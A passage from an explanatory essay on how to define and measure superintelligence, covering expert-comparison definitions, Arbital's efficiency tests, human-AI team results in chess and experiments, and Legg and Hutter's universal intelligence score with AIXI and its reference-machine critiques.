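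The definition still depends on which domains count. "Any task humans can do" is stricter than "virtually all", and the paper's abstract narrows it to anything important that people can do, so someone has to decide what is important. For tasks beyond human ability, Goldfeder and colleagues require "utility" but don't define it. They mention economic value and agreement within society as possible standards, and regard the choice as largely separate from their argument. But the choice affects how a machine is rated, because it might learn chess in a minute and plumbing in a year. Its average speed would then depend on how much each counts, just as system A's average score did. The definition also sets no deadline, so a machine that needed thirty years to surpass the lawyers would technically qualify.

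Their preference for specialists also reopens the question of what counts as one system. If system A could pass every task in the third domain to a specialist that scored 2, the pair would score 10, 10 and 2 and beat the experts in every domain. A collection of narrow machines could then be a superintelligence even if none of its members was. However, system A would need to recognize which specialist to use, and it might do this badly if it often misunderstands what its user wants.

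Measured learning speed also depends on the conditions of the test. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games whose rules the player must discover, so it comes fairly close to measuring adaptation. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the organizers' software and 99.9% with OpenAI's, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. OpenAI's software preserved the model's hidden reasoning between steps. With it, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of the levels it completed, R&D World reports, but it also used a lot of computing power. Astra therefore learned these games faster than a typical person when speed is measured in moves, but the result could differ if it were measured in hours or electricity.

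## Tests of whether people can still improve on the result

The definitions so far compare a machine's work with people's work. Another approach is to give people the machine's answer and see whether they can improve it. If nobody can, there is no need to decide how large a lead counts as "far above".

### Predictable errors and better plans

Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an entry in an online reference work on AI safety and mathematics, defines two versions of this test. An agent is epistemically efficient relative to a group of people if they can't predict the direction of its errors. A superintelligence would not know exactly how many hydrogen atoms a star contains, but nobody should be able to tell beforehand that its estimate will be 10% too high. If someone had a good reason to expect that error, the superintelligence could also find that reason and would already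 have corrected its estimate.

The closest existing example of a result people can't improve on is the price of a heavily traded share. Such prices are sometimes badly wrong, and they drop sharply when traders find out. But hardly anyone can reliably predict which large American companies' shares will rise or fall by 10% within a month, and most economists would doubt anyone who claimed to.

An agent is instrumentally efficient relative to a group of people if its plan always serves its own goals at least as well as the best plan they can think of. Arbital's example is a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. If someone predicts that it will follow plan X, but plan Y seems likely to produce more paperclips, the prediction is probably wrong. If the machine does follow X, either Y has a flaw that nobody noticed or X is better than it looks. Arbital calls an agent "almost surely superintelligent"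 if it is both epistemically and instrumentally efficient relative to all of humanity in every domain.

A share price is a hard estimate to beat, but nobody knows how to get a stock market to produce a plan, such as a design for a nuclear power station, that no engineer could improve. Corporations do make plans, but people can often see flaws in them. For example, a company's share price may jump when it dismisses its chief executive, because investors had known for years that he was a bad choice but had no way to profit from correcting the mistake. Arbital therefore does not count corporations as superintelligences. This reason is easier to apply than either of Bostrom's reasons for excluding the scientific community, because it doesn't depend on whether a group is a single intellect or on how powerful it is.

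### Far ahead but not efficient

Tic-tac-toe is a problem for definitions that demand a large margin, but not for this test, because no one can improve on perfect play.

A system can far outperform people and still fail such a test. Suppose a machine and a doctor each estimate how long patients will live. Neither is biased, their errors are unrelated, and the doctor's typical error is three times the machine's. The best combination weights each estimate by one over the square of its typical error, which gives the machine 90% of the weight and the doctor 10%. The combination's typical error is about 5% smaller than the machine's. When the doctor's figure is higher than the machine's, the truth is more likely to lie above the machine's figure than below it, so the doctor can predict the direction of the machine's errors better than chance. To become efficient, the machine would have to incorporate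 the relevant information that only the doctor has.

### One improvement refutes the claim

A single clear improvement is enough to show that a system is not efficient. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023) gives an example from the games of its author, a world champion of chess played by post or online over many months. A 2014 book on one opening recommended castling in a certain position, as did the engines (chess programs) of the time, though castling led to a drawn endgame. Edwards found a rook move and won. The engines could not calculate far enough ahead to establish that it was winning, so they were not efficient relative to him.

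The improvement has to be real, though. Someone who sells shares the day before a crash may just have been lucky, so refuting a claim of epistemic efficiency takes a series of predictions made in advance. Refuting a claim of instrumental efficiency takes a way to check that the other plan is better. This is possible in chess but usually not for peace settlements, where judges less able than the system would again have to compare the plans.

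Failing to find an improvement shows much less than finding one. Before Edwards played his rook move, the book and the engines agreed on castling, and a reader could easily have concluded that it was best. When he later checked his old games with modern engines, he found serious errors in almost all of them.

If people check 300 of a system's decisions, chosen at random, and can't improve any of them, they can be 95% confident that they could improve fewer than 1% of all its decisions. But if the system makes a million decisions a day, they might still be able to improve nearly 10,000 of them. The test also doesn't rule out improvements that other people might find, or that the same people might find with another month.

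One reader of the Arbital entry offers a proof that would make such checks unnecessary. It assumes that an AI corrects any bias it knows about, and that a superintelligence is better than people at every task. Predicting the superintelligence's remaining errors is one of those tasks, so the superintelligence would already have foreseen and corrected any error that people could foresee. The argument is fairly convincing if "every" is meant literally. If a superintelligence needs to excel only at "virtually all" tasks, noticing its own errors could be one of the exceptions. The proof also assumes superintelligence in order to show efficiency, so it can't help anyone decide whether a particular system is superintelligent.

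### "Human obsolescence"

Genewein and colleagues considered a similar definition before settling on their comparison with large groups of experts. Under this alternative, a system is an ASI if its general intelligence score is virtually the same whether it works alone or with a large group of people. They call this "human obsolescence".

They give two reasons for not adopting it. One is that it is harder to meet, perhaps much harder, because people who work with AI may keep contributing long after the AI has overtaken them. A system could outperform 20,000 experts equipped with the technology of 2010 and still do slightly better with those experts' help. Such a system would be an ASI under their main definition but not under this one.

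Their other reason is that the name invites a misunderstanding. Even if people could no longer add useful thinking, someone would still have to use the system to produce things that people want. This objection is partly about the word "obsolescence", but it also points to a gap in the definition. If a client tells a superhuman architect that she hates stairs, she will get a better house, and whoever runs the test has to decide whether she improved the architect's work or merely explained the task.

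Someone still has to choose a tolerance for "virtually the same", and measuring the difference requires a score. But people can more easily agree that a difference is close to zero than on how large a lead is "great". The definition is also unclear about groups that make the system's results worse. Real groups often do this, although a well-organized group could in principle avoid it by accepting the system's answer.

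### People and engines in chess

Chess players have tried hard to improve on superhuman machines. From 2005, "freestyle" tournaments let contestants use any help they liked, from computers or other people. ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) reports that Hydra, a 16-processor machine playing with no human involvement, scored 3.5 out of 8 in the main round of the first big tournament. A team called ZackS scored 6.5 and later beat a grandmaster's team in the final. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) identifies ZackS as two amateurs from New Hampshire, rated 1685 and 1398, who used three computers. In an essay quoted in HiLobrow's *Chess Match (11)*, Kasparov credited their skill at getting the computers to look deeply into the right positions.

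Human help did not guarantee success even then. A 32-processor Hydra with human help scored only 4 out of 8, although its operators had installed a new, barely tested version two days before the event. The team running Hydra won the second tournament.

By 2014, human-led teams had only a small advantage over chess engines playing alone. *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) reports that after 18 of the tournament's 29 rounds, the teams had won 24, drawn 59 and lost 13 of their 96 games against engines. That score of 53.5 to 42.5 is a lead of about 40 Elo points. If the two sides had been equally strong, luck would produce a gap at least this large about 7% of the time. The teams also played White, which moves first, in 54 of the games, and 20 of their 24 wins came in those games. One private engine on powerful hardware scored evenly against the teams over 30 games.

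Nickel writes that the humans still decided which lines deserved more time, compared several programs and chose between moves that the engines rated equally. They also lost time operating the software and made mistakes. In 2017 an engine playing alone won a freestyle tournament, and the best human-led team came third. Marginal Revolution's *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (2024) describes a program that chooses which engine to trust in a given position, which had been the humans' main job. In a comment that avturchin reposted in *Gwern about centaurs* (2018), the writer Gwern estimates that human-engine teams had the advantage for barely a decade in chess and for at most a year in Go.

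Even in chess, people can disagree about what counts as an improvement. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* used a later engine, Stockfish 4, to assess 850 performances by freestyle teams from 2005 to 2008 and almost as many by computers from those years. The teams took 85 of the top 100 places when ranked by how often they chose the same move as Stockfish, but did slightly worse than the computers when ranked by the average size of their errors.

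Correspondence chess, in which players have days for each move and may use engines, now produces almost nothing but draws. The world championship final that ended in August 2025 had 126 draws and 10 wins, and Tani (2025), in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, explains that all ten wins came about because one player died. This looks like human obsolescence, but there were people on both sides of every game. They may all have contributed something, or perfect chess may simply be a draw, as perfect tic-tac-toe is. A better test would be a long match between an engine and a person using the same engine, with equal hardware and time. Edwards still saw some hope for people in slow manoeuvres behind a fixed wall of pawns, where a plan can take more than fifty moves. (He had won only two games in his own championship final, one of them because of a clerical error.)

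Chess engines are far stronger than unaided people, but that is a separate matter from whether people can improve on an engine's moves. In 2025 an engine beat Hikaru Nakamura, then ranked second in the world, by 14 to 2 in fast games although it started each one without a knight, according to The Spectator's *Man and machine* (2025). Nakamura might still occasionally improve on an engine's move if he had a week to think.

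### Experiments with ordinary participants

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) combined the results of 420 papers in which people worked with generative AI. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked 30 papers at each stage. Over 1,955 comparisons, people with AI did better than people alone by an average of 0.53 standard deviations. Only 171 of the comparisons also had results for AI alone. In those, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35 standard deviations, though results varied a great deal between experiments.

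The same three researchers had found a similar pattern in 2024 in 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that in those experiments, adding the AI raised performance by 0.46 standard deviations over people working alone when the people were better than the AI, while adding people lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations compared with the AI alone when the AI was better.

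If these participants were the group in DeepMind's alternative definition, they would count as obsolete, and even as a hindrance. Yet *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 106 experiments appeared between 2020 and 2023, and nobody would call the AI of those years superintelligent. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) describes one judgement task from the 2024 analysis in which the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55% and people with the AI 69%. The AI was wrong in more than a quarter of cases, which left plenty of room for improvement. If its mistakes were unrelated to the people's, at least one of the two was right in about 88% of cases. Someone who always knew which to trust would then have scored 15 percentage points higher than the AI alone, but the participants who worked with the AI scored 4 points lower than it did.

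People seem to find it hard to know when to overrule an AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites an experiment in which radiologists' accuracy fell from roughly 80% to between 20% and 45% when a supposed AI gave them wrong suggestions. But *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 results and found that most left out features that help people learn, such as telling them whether their answers were right. In studies that gave this feedback along with explanations from the AI, people and AI together tended to do better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results when people and AI divided the work, although neither analysis can show cause and effect.

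A test of whether people can still improve on a system's results has to measure the best improvement people could make. Experiments with a few hundred volunteers rarely measure that, and an examiner who used untrained volunteers would pass systems far too early.

### Who tries, and with what

Arbital defines efficiency "relative to you", which makes sense because people differ in their ability to improve on an engine's moves. An ordinary player should treat a modern chess engine as instrumentally efficient, because any move that looks like a mistake to that player almost certainly isn't one. When the entry was written, a grandmaster with hours to think could still sometimes find a better move. Chess skill isn't the only factor, since the two amateurs from New Hampshire used engines more effectively than grandmasters did.

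The answer can also depend on how much time each side has. In one game at the 2014 tournament, a player missed a winning queen check because several engines rated it as no better than a draw. His opponent was running another engine, Komodo, and saw how strong the move was. In later tests on one computer, Stockfish took three minutes to find the move, and Houdini took 80 minutes to start ranking it first. A person with Komodo could thus have improved on Stockfish's choice if Stockfish had run for one minute, but not if it had run for five.

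It is debatable whether that improvement would belong to the person or to Komodo. Genewein and colleagues don't specify whether the people in their alternative definition may use other AI systems. If they may, the existence of one system could prevent a rival from qualifying as superintelligent, and vice versa, as under Altman's proposal. Anyone with a calculator can average the estimates of two equally accurate systems with unrelated errors, and the average has a typical error about 29% smaller than either system's. Barring other AI would avoid this problem, but the test would no longer show whether people using their usual tools can add anything.

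Another reader of the Arbital entry doubts that efficiency is the right threshold. The reader argues that it affects how hard it is for people to do anything useful, but that neither the economic value of AI nor the problem of making it safe changes much at the point where AI becomes better in every way. A machine that could outwit every government would be dangerous even if its weather forecasts were predictably half a degree too warm. Someone replying on the same page agrees that efficiency is often a stronger assumption than an argument needs, and defends the idea mainly as a quick answer to people who predict that a very capable AI will do something even though anyone can think of a better way to reach its goal.

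## Universal intelligence: a score over all computable tasks

Every definition so far needs people, either as a comparison for the system or to look for improvements in its work. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) proposed a score that doesn't need them. It was meant to apply equally to people, dogs, robots and chatbots, and they rejected an IQ-style scale because some machines might outperform others by many orders of magnitude. They distilled dozens of existing definitions into one sentence, that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and then turned it into a formula.

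### Agents, environments and rewards

An agent is anything that chooses actions, and its environment is everything it interacts with. At each turn, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, a number between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible. Nobody explains the task, because some agents don't understand language. The agent has to work out what to do from the rewards, as a dog does when trained with treats.

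In Legg and Hutter's example, a player guesses how many heads will come up when someone tosses two coins, and wins a dollar for each correct guess. If the coins are fair, one head is the most likely result, and a player who always guesses "one" wins half the time. If the coins are heavily biased towards heads, a good player notices after a few rounds and switches to "two". Almost any task fits this scheme. A chess environment, for instance, could give a reward only for winning the game.

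Which of two agents earns more reward can depend on how long they run. Suppose one agent quickly learns to earn 0.9 per turn. Another explores for 80 turns, earning 0.2 on average, and then earns 1.0 per turn. After 100 turns the first agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 turns the second leads by 936 to 900. To avoid choosing a cut-off, Legg and Hutter include only environments whose rewards never total more than 1, however long the interaction lasts. Some of these environments give most of their reward early, which favours fast learners, while others give it late. An agent's result in an environment is its expected total reward there, which always lies between 0 and 1.

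Apart from this limit, the score covers every environment that a computer program could simulate. These environments can involve chance, as long as a program can calculate the probabilities. If a computer could in principle simulate the physical world, as Legg and Hutter think likely, the score covers any task that people or machines could face.

### Why simple environments count for more

There are infinitely many such environments, so they can't all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to the simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, because "add 2" is a simple rule. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 when k is 1, 2, 3 and 4, and its next value is 58. Legg and Hutter consider it intelligent to expect 10, and they want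 the score to reward agents that reason this way. Giving more weight to environments with simple rules achieves this on average.

They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print it in a loop. A trillion random digits almost certainly have no description much shorter than the full list. (The exact length depends on the programming language, or "reference machine", a problem for the next section.) An environment of complexity K has a weight of 2^(−K), so each additional bit halves the weight. The universal intelligence of an agent π is

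Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every admitted environment μ, K(μ) is the environment's complexity, and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in it.

Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits:

| Complexity | Weight | Agent A's reward | Agent B's reward | A's weighted reward | B's weighted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
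| 2 bits | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.225 |
| 3 bits | 0.125 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.0125 | 0.1125 |
| **Total** | | | | **0.5125** | **0.5875** |

B's lead is small even though its unweighted average (0.77) is almost twice A's (0.40). If B had scored 0.3 instead of 0.5 in the simplest environment, its total would have been 0.4875 and A would have won, despite doing far worse in the other two.

Deep Blue would score very low. It could only play chess, which has little weight because describing it takes a fairly long program. Legg and Hutter expect Deep Blue to score lower than a very basic learning program that only records which actions have earned rewards after each observation. An enormously complex environment can still be easy, because it may give the full reward whatever the agent does.

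The formula determines which domains count and how much weight each one gets, so nobody has to decide whether medicine is one domain or many. But the result is a weighted average, so an agent could score very high and still be very bad at something people care about if the environments in which it fails have little total weight.

### AIXI and a threshold for superintelligence

Hutter had already described the agent with the highest possible score, which he called AIXI. It chooses each action in three steps:

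1. It treats every computable environment as a possible account of its situation, and initially considers simple environments more probable.
2. It updates these probabilities to fit the observations and rewards it has received so far.
3. It works out what might follow from each available action, and picks the action with the highest expected future reward.

AIXI tries an unfamiliar action when the knowledge it might gain is likely to lead to more reward later, so it needs no separate instruction to explore.

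Hutter proved that no agent has a higher weighted average than AIXI over all the environments, but AIXI doesn't get the best result in every one, and no agent could. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" He hands over the note if the player says yes and keeps it if the player says no. By the thirteenth note, any intelligent player has learned to say yes, but the man shoots anyone who says yes to that note. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive.

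Superintelligence could be defined as scoring above some threshold on this scale. The threshold would have to be lower than AIXI's score, which is the maximum, and, if superintelligence is to mean more than human ability, higher than the human score. Nobody knows either number. Legg and Hutter expect people to do well in extremely simple environments, but they point out that much of the brain is specialized for information from human senses. They say it is hard to know "without experimental results" whether people would score much higher than some existing learning programs. A definition that requires a large margin over the human score might also be impossible to meet. If people scored 0.6 and AIXI scored 0.7, no possible system could have twice the human score.

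Legg and Hutter co-wrote *From AGI to ASI* with Genewein and others, but the paper uses the score only as background. They call their use of it "not literal" and decline to set a threshold for either AGI or ASI. The paper places both on a continuum that ends with AIXI, but its working definition of ASI relies on groups of human experts. They suggest that anyone who finds "all computable tasks" too broad could restrict the score to tasks that interest people now or could in the future. But a strict restriction would invalidate many of the proofs about AIXI, and someone would have to decide which tasks qualify.

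They also warn against comparing AIXI directly with a trained chatbot. AIXI is a method of learning, so it should be compared with an untrained model together with its training procedure. A trained model should be compared with a version of AIXI that has seen the same training data.

### Why nobody can compute the score

An environment's complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces it. One could look for that program by running every program shorter than a known one, but some programs run forever, and no general method can identify all of them. A programmer who has written a 500-bit program for an environment therefore knows that its complexity is at most 500 bits, but usually can't prove that no shorter program exists. The formula also sums over infinitely many environments, each of which may last forever. AIXI can't be computed either. Genewein and colleagues note that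 programs can approximate AIXI and improve with more computing power, but the straightforward versions need very rapidly growing amounts of computing power to improve steadily.

Legg and Hutter reply that a definition doesn't have to be a practical test. Mathematicians define an infinite sequence as random if it has no significant regularity of any kind, although nobody can check for every kind. If they defined randomness as passing a fixed list of tests, someone could construct an obviously patterned sequence that passed them all. Legg and Hutter conclude it is better to define the ideal exactly and then keep improving the tests.

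That is a good defence of the score as a research ideal, but it doesn't help a regulator or forecaster decide whether a particular system qualifies. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025), a study of the energy intelligent systems use, calls the score "practically uncomputable" and replaces it with a finite list of weighted tasks. That makes the calculation easy, but someone again has to choose the tasks and weights.

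### Testing programs in random environments

*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) estimates the score from a sample of environments. Each environment is a program generated at random, one bit at a time. Every additional bit halves the chance of generating a particular program, so short programs come up more often and the results need no further weighting. An agent's average reward over the sample is its "Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient", or AIQ.

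Legg and Veness wrote the environments in BF, a programming language with only eight symbols, and added a ninth for random events. They ran each program twice, the second time with gains and losses reversed, so that an agent acting at random would score zero. They discarded any program that needed more than 1,000 computing steps in a single turn, because in practice a program that takes too long is as useless as one that never stops. About 90% of programs stayed within the limit.

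Almost 40% of the programs had ten symbols or fewer. A significant share still had twenty or more, because there are so many long programs even though each one is improbable. Legg and Veness looked at some of the environments and could not understand many of those with about thirty symbols.

When each trial lasted 100,000 turns, the agents finished in the order that Legg and Veness expected. From lowest to highest, they were a random agent, an agent that tracked only the average reward for each action, three increasingly sophisticated learning programs, and MC-AIXI, a practical approximation to AIXI. Small changes to the programming language did not change the order. In shorter trials, however, MC-AIXI lost its lead because it learned slowly, so which agent counted as the most intelligent depended on the length of the trials.

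These results show that the estimate can rank simple programs sensibly. They are of little use for judging superintelligence, because all the agents were very limited and no people took the test. At four seconds per turn, a person would need more than four and a half days without sleep to finish one trial of 100,000 turns. Most agents completed 10,000 trials, which would take a person about 127 years.

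### Twenty people and a simple learning program

In *Comparing humans and AI agents*, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011) designed a related test that a person could finish in about 20 minutes. They gave it to 20 students and staff from a university department and to Q-learning, a standard learning program. Q-learning keeps a table of each action's estimated value in each situation and adjusts it after every reward.

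The test consisted of seven games, played on between three and nine connected cells. Two characters, called Good and Evil, moved around the cells in a repeating pattern. Good left positive rewards and Evil left negative ones, but the player had to find out which was which. The screen showed both characters as neutral symbols so that people could not guess from their appearance. Each game lasted between 20 and 80 turns, with 350 turns in total across the seven games. Rewards ranged from −1 to 1, and a player who moved at random could expect an average of 0.

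People averaged 0.237 and Q-learning 0.259, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.51). The data are compatible with people being anywhere from about 0.05 better to about 0.09 worse. Both scored lower on more complex patterns, though the correlation between complexity and score was stronger for Q-learning (−0.44) than for people (−0.26).

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues did not consider Q-learning very intelligent, and inferred that the test was probably not general enough. Some features of the experiment favoured the program. They had chosen its settings by trying 400 combinations on similar games, and the games were much simpler than the theory allows, since Good and Evil never reacted to the player. *The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone* (Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2012), a later account, adds that each game was independent of the others, so people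 could not use what they learned in one to win the next. Legg and Veness suspect that simple random patterns suit algorithms better than people.

These explanations are plausible. But the researchers had more confidence that people are more intelligent than Q-learning than they had in the test, so they blamed the test when the two conflicted. In Carnap's terms, the test failed the requirement of similarity to the old concept. Someone who trusted the formula completely could instead have concluded that people are less universally intelligent than they think, a possibility Legg and Hutter had raised. Either way, defining superintelligence as "far above the human score" would be unreliable on a test like this one, because a somewhat better learning program might beat people by a wide margin and still be unable to hold a conversation.

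### Newer tests

The same research group later studied environments that several agents share. In *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments*, Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo (2012) compared learning programs in games of cooperation and competition. This addressed one weakness of the earlier test, in which the other characters ignored the player.

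A separate line of work uses series like those in IQ tests. The C-test, which Hernández-Orallo and a colleague introduced in 1998, asks for the next letter in a series and grades each series by the shortest and fastest program that produces it. People's scores correlated strongly with their results on a conventional IQ test. But in 2003 other researchers found that fairly simple programs could do well on IQ tests, which made such series look like a poor measure of machine intelligence.

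*Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) updates the idea by using a language model as the reference machine. A problem might begin "Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro", and the solver has to realize that these are Mediterranean countries in clockwise order. To estimate a problem's difficulty, a program searches for the hint that takes the fewest bits to encode and enables a small language model to continue the sequence correctly. A hint takes more bits when the model assigns its wording a lower probability, given the sequence. The difficulty also includes the logarithm of the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the model processes to reach its answer.

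Each additional bit doubles the estimated effort needed to search for the solution, so a problem 20 bits harder needs about a million times as much searching. If these estimates are right, "far above" has a clear meaning on this scale, which it lacks on the IQ scale. The scale can also extend beyond what any person or machine can currently solve, because the examiner starts from the rule and doesn't have to discover it.

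An AI generated 151 sequences, of which 51 passed all the checks. Hernández-Orallo gave these 51 to twelve language models, which succeeded less often as the estimated difficulty rose (correlation −0.79). According to the fitted curve, the strongest model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had less than a one-in-three chance of solving a problem rated above about 190 bits. The hardest problem was rated at 380 bits. But few problems were rated above 190 bits, and three of the 51 had a simpler reading than the intended one. In one of these three, the models continued the rhyme "Mary had a little lamb".

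The test does not approximate Legg and Hutter's score, because it involves no actions or exploration and grades problems by how hard the solution is to find, whereas their formula weights environments by the length of their descriptions. Hernández-Orallo prefers his approach partly because he thinks simple, uninteresting environments dominate Legg and Hutter's score. But no people took his test, so nobody knows how many bits the best human solver could reach or how far above that a superintelligence would have to be.

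Another new test, SuperARC, was published in *Nature Communications* in 2026 and is presented in the paper's title as a test for artificial superintelligence. It also involves finding the patterns behind sequences, but most of the sequences contain only zeros and ones, so knowledge of human culture gives no advantage. Language models mostly responded with the equivalent of an instruction to print the sequence. Hernández-Orallo objects that SuperARC doesn't rule out other ways to continue a sequence, so an answer marked wrong may follow an equally simple rule. He includes cultural knowledge as part of intelligence in his own test.

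## Why the universal score is disputed

Legg and Hutter's score weights each environment by the length of its shortest program, but that length depends on the programming language. Anyone who uses the score must first choose a reference machine, an idealized computer that can run any program and has its own language, and there is no standard choice. Legg and Veness compare two options. On a machine that resembles Lisp, a language for handling lists, environments that are easy to describe with lists have short programs and therefore large weights. On a machine that resembles Prolog, a language of logical rules, environments with a logical structure count for more.

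The choice of machine can reverse a ranking. Agents A and B, from the earlier example, faced three environments with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits, and B scored higher. Suppose a second machine lacks an instruction that the second and third environments rely on, which adds two bits to the complexity of each.

| Environment | A's reward | B's reward | Complexity and weight, first machine | Complexity and weight, second machine |
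|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1 bit (0.5) | 1 bit (0.5) |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 2 bits (0.25) | 4 bits (0.0625) |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 3 bits (0.125) | 5 bits (0.03125) |
| **A's total** | | | **0.5125** | **0.466** |
| **B's total** | | | **0.5875** | **0.334** |

Both agents behave as before, but A now scores higher, and by a larger margin than B did. If A were a person and B a candidate superintelligence, B would exceed human ability on the first machine and fall short of it on the second.

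### The dogmatic prior

A machine chosen for the purpose can do much more than swap two agents. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the wrong machine can make AIXI, the ideal agent with the highest possible score, do almost as badly as any agent could. (Hutter invented AIXI, so these results count against his own theory.) AIXI needs a reference machine too, because it initially treats environments with short programs as more probable. These initial probabilities are its "prior". A harmful prior takes four steps to build:

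1. Choose any policy (a rule for choosing actions) that a computer could follow, such as always doing nothing.
2. Describe an environment that looks exactly like what AIXI would ordinarily expect as long as the agent follows the policy. After the first departure, it gives zero reward for ever.
3. Choose a reference machine on which this punishing environment has a short program, so that AIXI initially considers it, say, 100 times as probable as its ordinary expectations.
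4. Let AIXI run. While it follows the policy, both possibilities predict the same observations, so nothing it sees can change the odds of 100 to 1.

On a scale from 0 to 1, AIXI's expected future reward for departing from the policy is at most 1/101, even if it would earn the maximum whenever the punishment turned out not to exist. If the policy offers more than that, AIXI keeps following it and never discovers that there was no punishment. It might try something else only if the policy's expected reward fell that low. Leike and Hutter call a prior that has this effect "dogmatic". In a task that rewards each correctly predicted bit, an AIXI with such a prior can go on getting one bit in three right forever, while an agent that guesses at random gets half of them right.

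AIXI can therefore score close to the minimum. A program can use a table to copy the first million actions of an agent that earns as little reward as possible. Later actions hardly matter, because Leike and Hutter use a version of the score that gives less weight to distant rewards. An AIXI that is dogmatic about following this table will score almost as badly as the original agent. The table still earns a little, since some environments give reward whatever the agent does, but AIXI will still follow the table if the punishing environment is made probable enough.

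One can also keep AIXI fixed and change the machine that sets the scores. Some machines give 99% of the weight to an environment that pays zero reward forever if an agent starts with AIXI's first action, and full reward forever if it starts with any other. On such a machine, AIXI scores at most 0.01, and any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.99.

The dogmatic construction can also favour weak agents. If the reference machine gives a large weight to an environment that punishes every departure from some policy, an agent that follows the policy scores close to the maximum possible on that machine, though that maximum may itself be low. The policy can be to do nothing, so a completely passive agent can score close to the maximum. In principle, a company could design a reference machine on which hardly any agent could beat the company's own chatbot.

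If only a fixed number of turns count, there is even a machine on which all agents get the same score. Every program on it begins with a string of bits that determines the turns on which the agent's two actions swap meanings. All patterns of swaps have equal weight, so neither action is better on average.

### Why the invariance theorem does not rescue the ranking

Mathematicians have always known that complexity depends on the machine, but they usually treat this as harmless because of the invariance theorem. Any reference machine can run another machine's programs if it first reads a translator. Switching machines therefore changes the complexity of every environment by at most the same amount, the length of a translator. A translator of 1,000 bits makes little difference to something whose shortest description takes a billion bits. *Realism about the external world* (2026) explains that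 researchers in the field regard the choice of machine as largely insignificant, and that the theorems they prove hold for every machine.

The theorem limits how much an environment's complexity can change, but the score depends on weights, and each additional bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. A difference of 10 bits can change the weight by a factor of about 1,000, and a difference of 100 bits by about 10^30. Agents A and B changed places because of a difference of only two bits, even though the theorem holds in that example, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that rankings stay the same.

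Even requiring short translators between the two machines would not exclude the dogmatic one. Leike and Hutter show that, with the threshold of 0.01 used above, a 7-bit translator is enough to run the ordinary machine's programs on the dogmatic one. A translator in the other direction has to describe the policy, but it can be very short if the policy is to do nothing.

The theorem is much more useful for prediction than for action. A program that predicts a sequence on the "wrong" machine makes a limited number of extra mistakes, which hardly matter over a long enough sequence. The program receives the next bit whatever it guessed, so it can correct itself. But an agent that acts observes only the results of the actions it took, and a single action may end its chances of reward. Leike and Hutter therefore describe AIXI as a relative theory of intelligence, which depends on the choice of machine.

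### Half the score from one game of chess

Six years earlier, Hibbard's *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* had shown how to give a single environment nearly all the weight. Suppose the environment is a game of chess. On his machine, the one-bit program "1" runs the game. A program that begins with between one and ten 0s followed by a 1 does nothing. Running any other environment takes eleven 0s followed by its usual program. Chess then has a complexity of 1 bit and a weight of one half, while all the other environments together weigh less than 0.001.

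On this machine, Deep Blue's score would rise from very low to close to 0.5 if it reliably beat the opponent in the game, and no agent could score more than 0.001 higher.

*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (Alexander, 2019) proves that a single environment cannot measure intelligence if it always responds to the same actions in the same way. For any agent that does well there, another agent can earn the same reward by repeating the first agent's actions in order while ignoring its own observations. For example, if a chess opponent always gave the same replies to the same moves, a simpler program that replayed Deep Blue's moves from one winning game would win as often as Deep Blue.

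### Is simplicity the right thing to reward?

These machines are contrived, but even on an ordinary machine the score may give too much weight to simple environments. Alexander points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet those at or below 100 bits determine almost the whole score. A hundred bits is about the length of a twelve-letter word in a text file. Performing perfectly instead of failing in one 10-bit environment adds as much to the score as doing so in 1,024 20-bit environments. Hibbard worries that an agent could get lucky with its first few actions in the simplest environments and gain a lead that a more intelligent agent could never make up in hard ones.

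Some concentration of weight is unavoidable. If infinitely many environments share a finite total weight, a finite number of them must carry 99.9% of it, whatever the weights are. A critic can therefore object only to which environments those are.

Hibbard objects to giving shorter programs more weight, in a passage he kept although the paper's reviewers discouraged it. Occam's razor favors short programs as explanations of what an agent has seen. In the score, however, the programs are the problems the agent is tested on. Longer programs pose harder problems, so arguably they should count for more.

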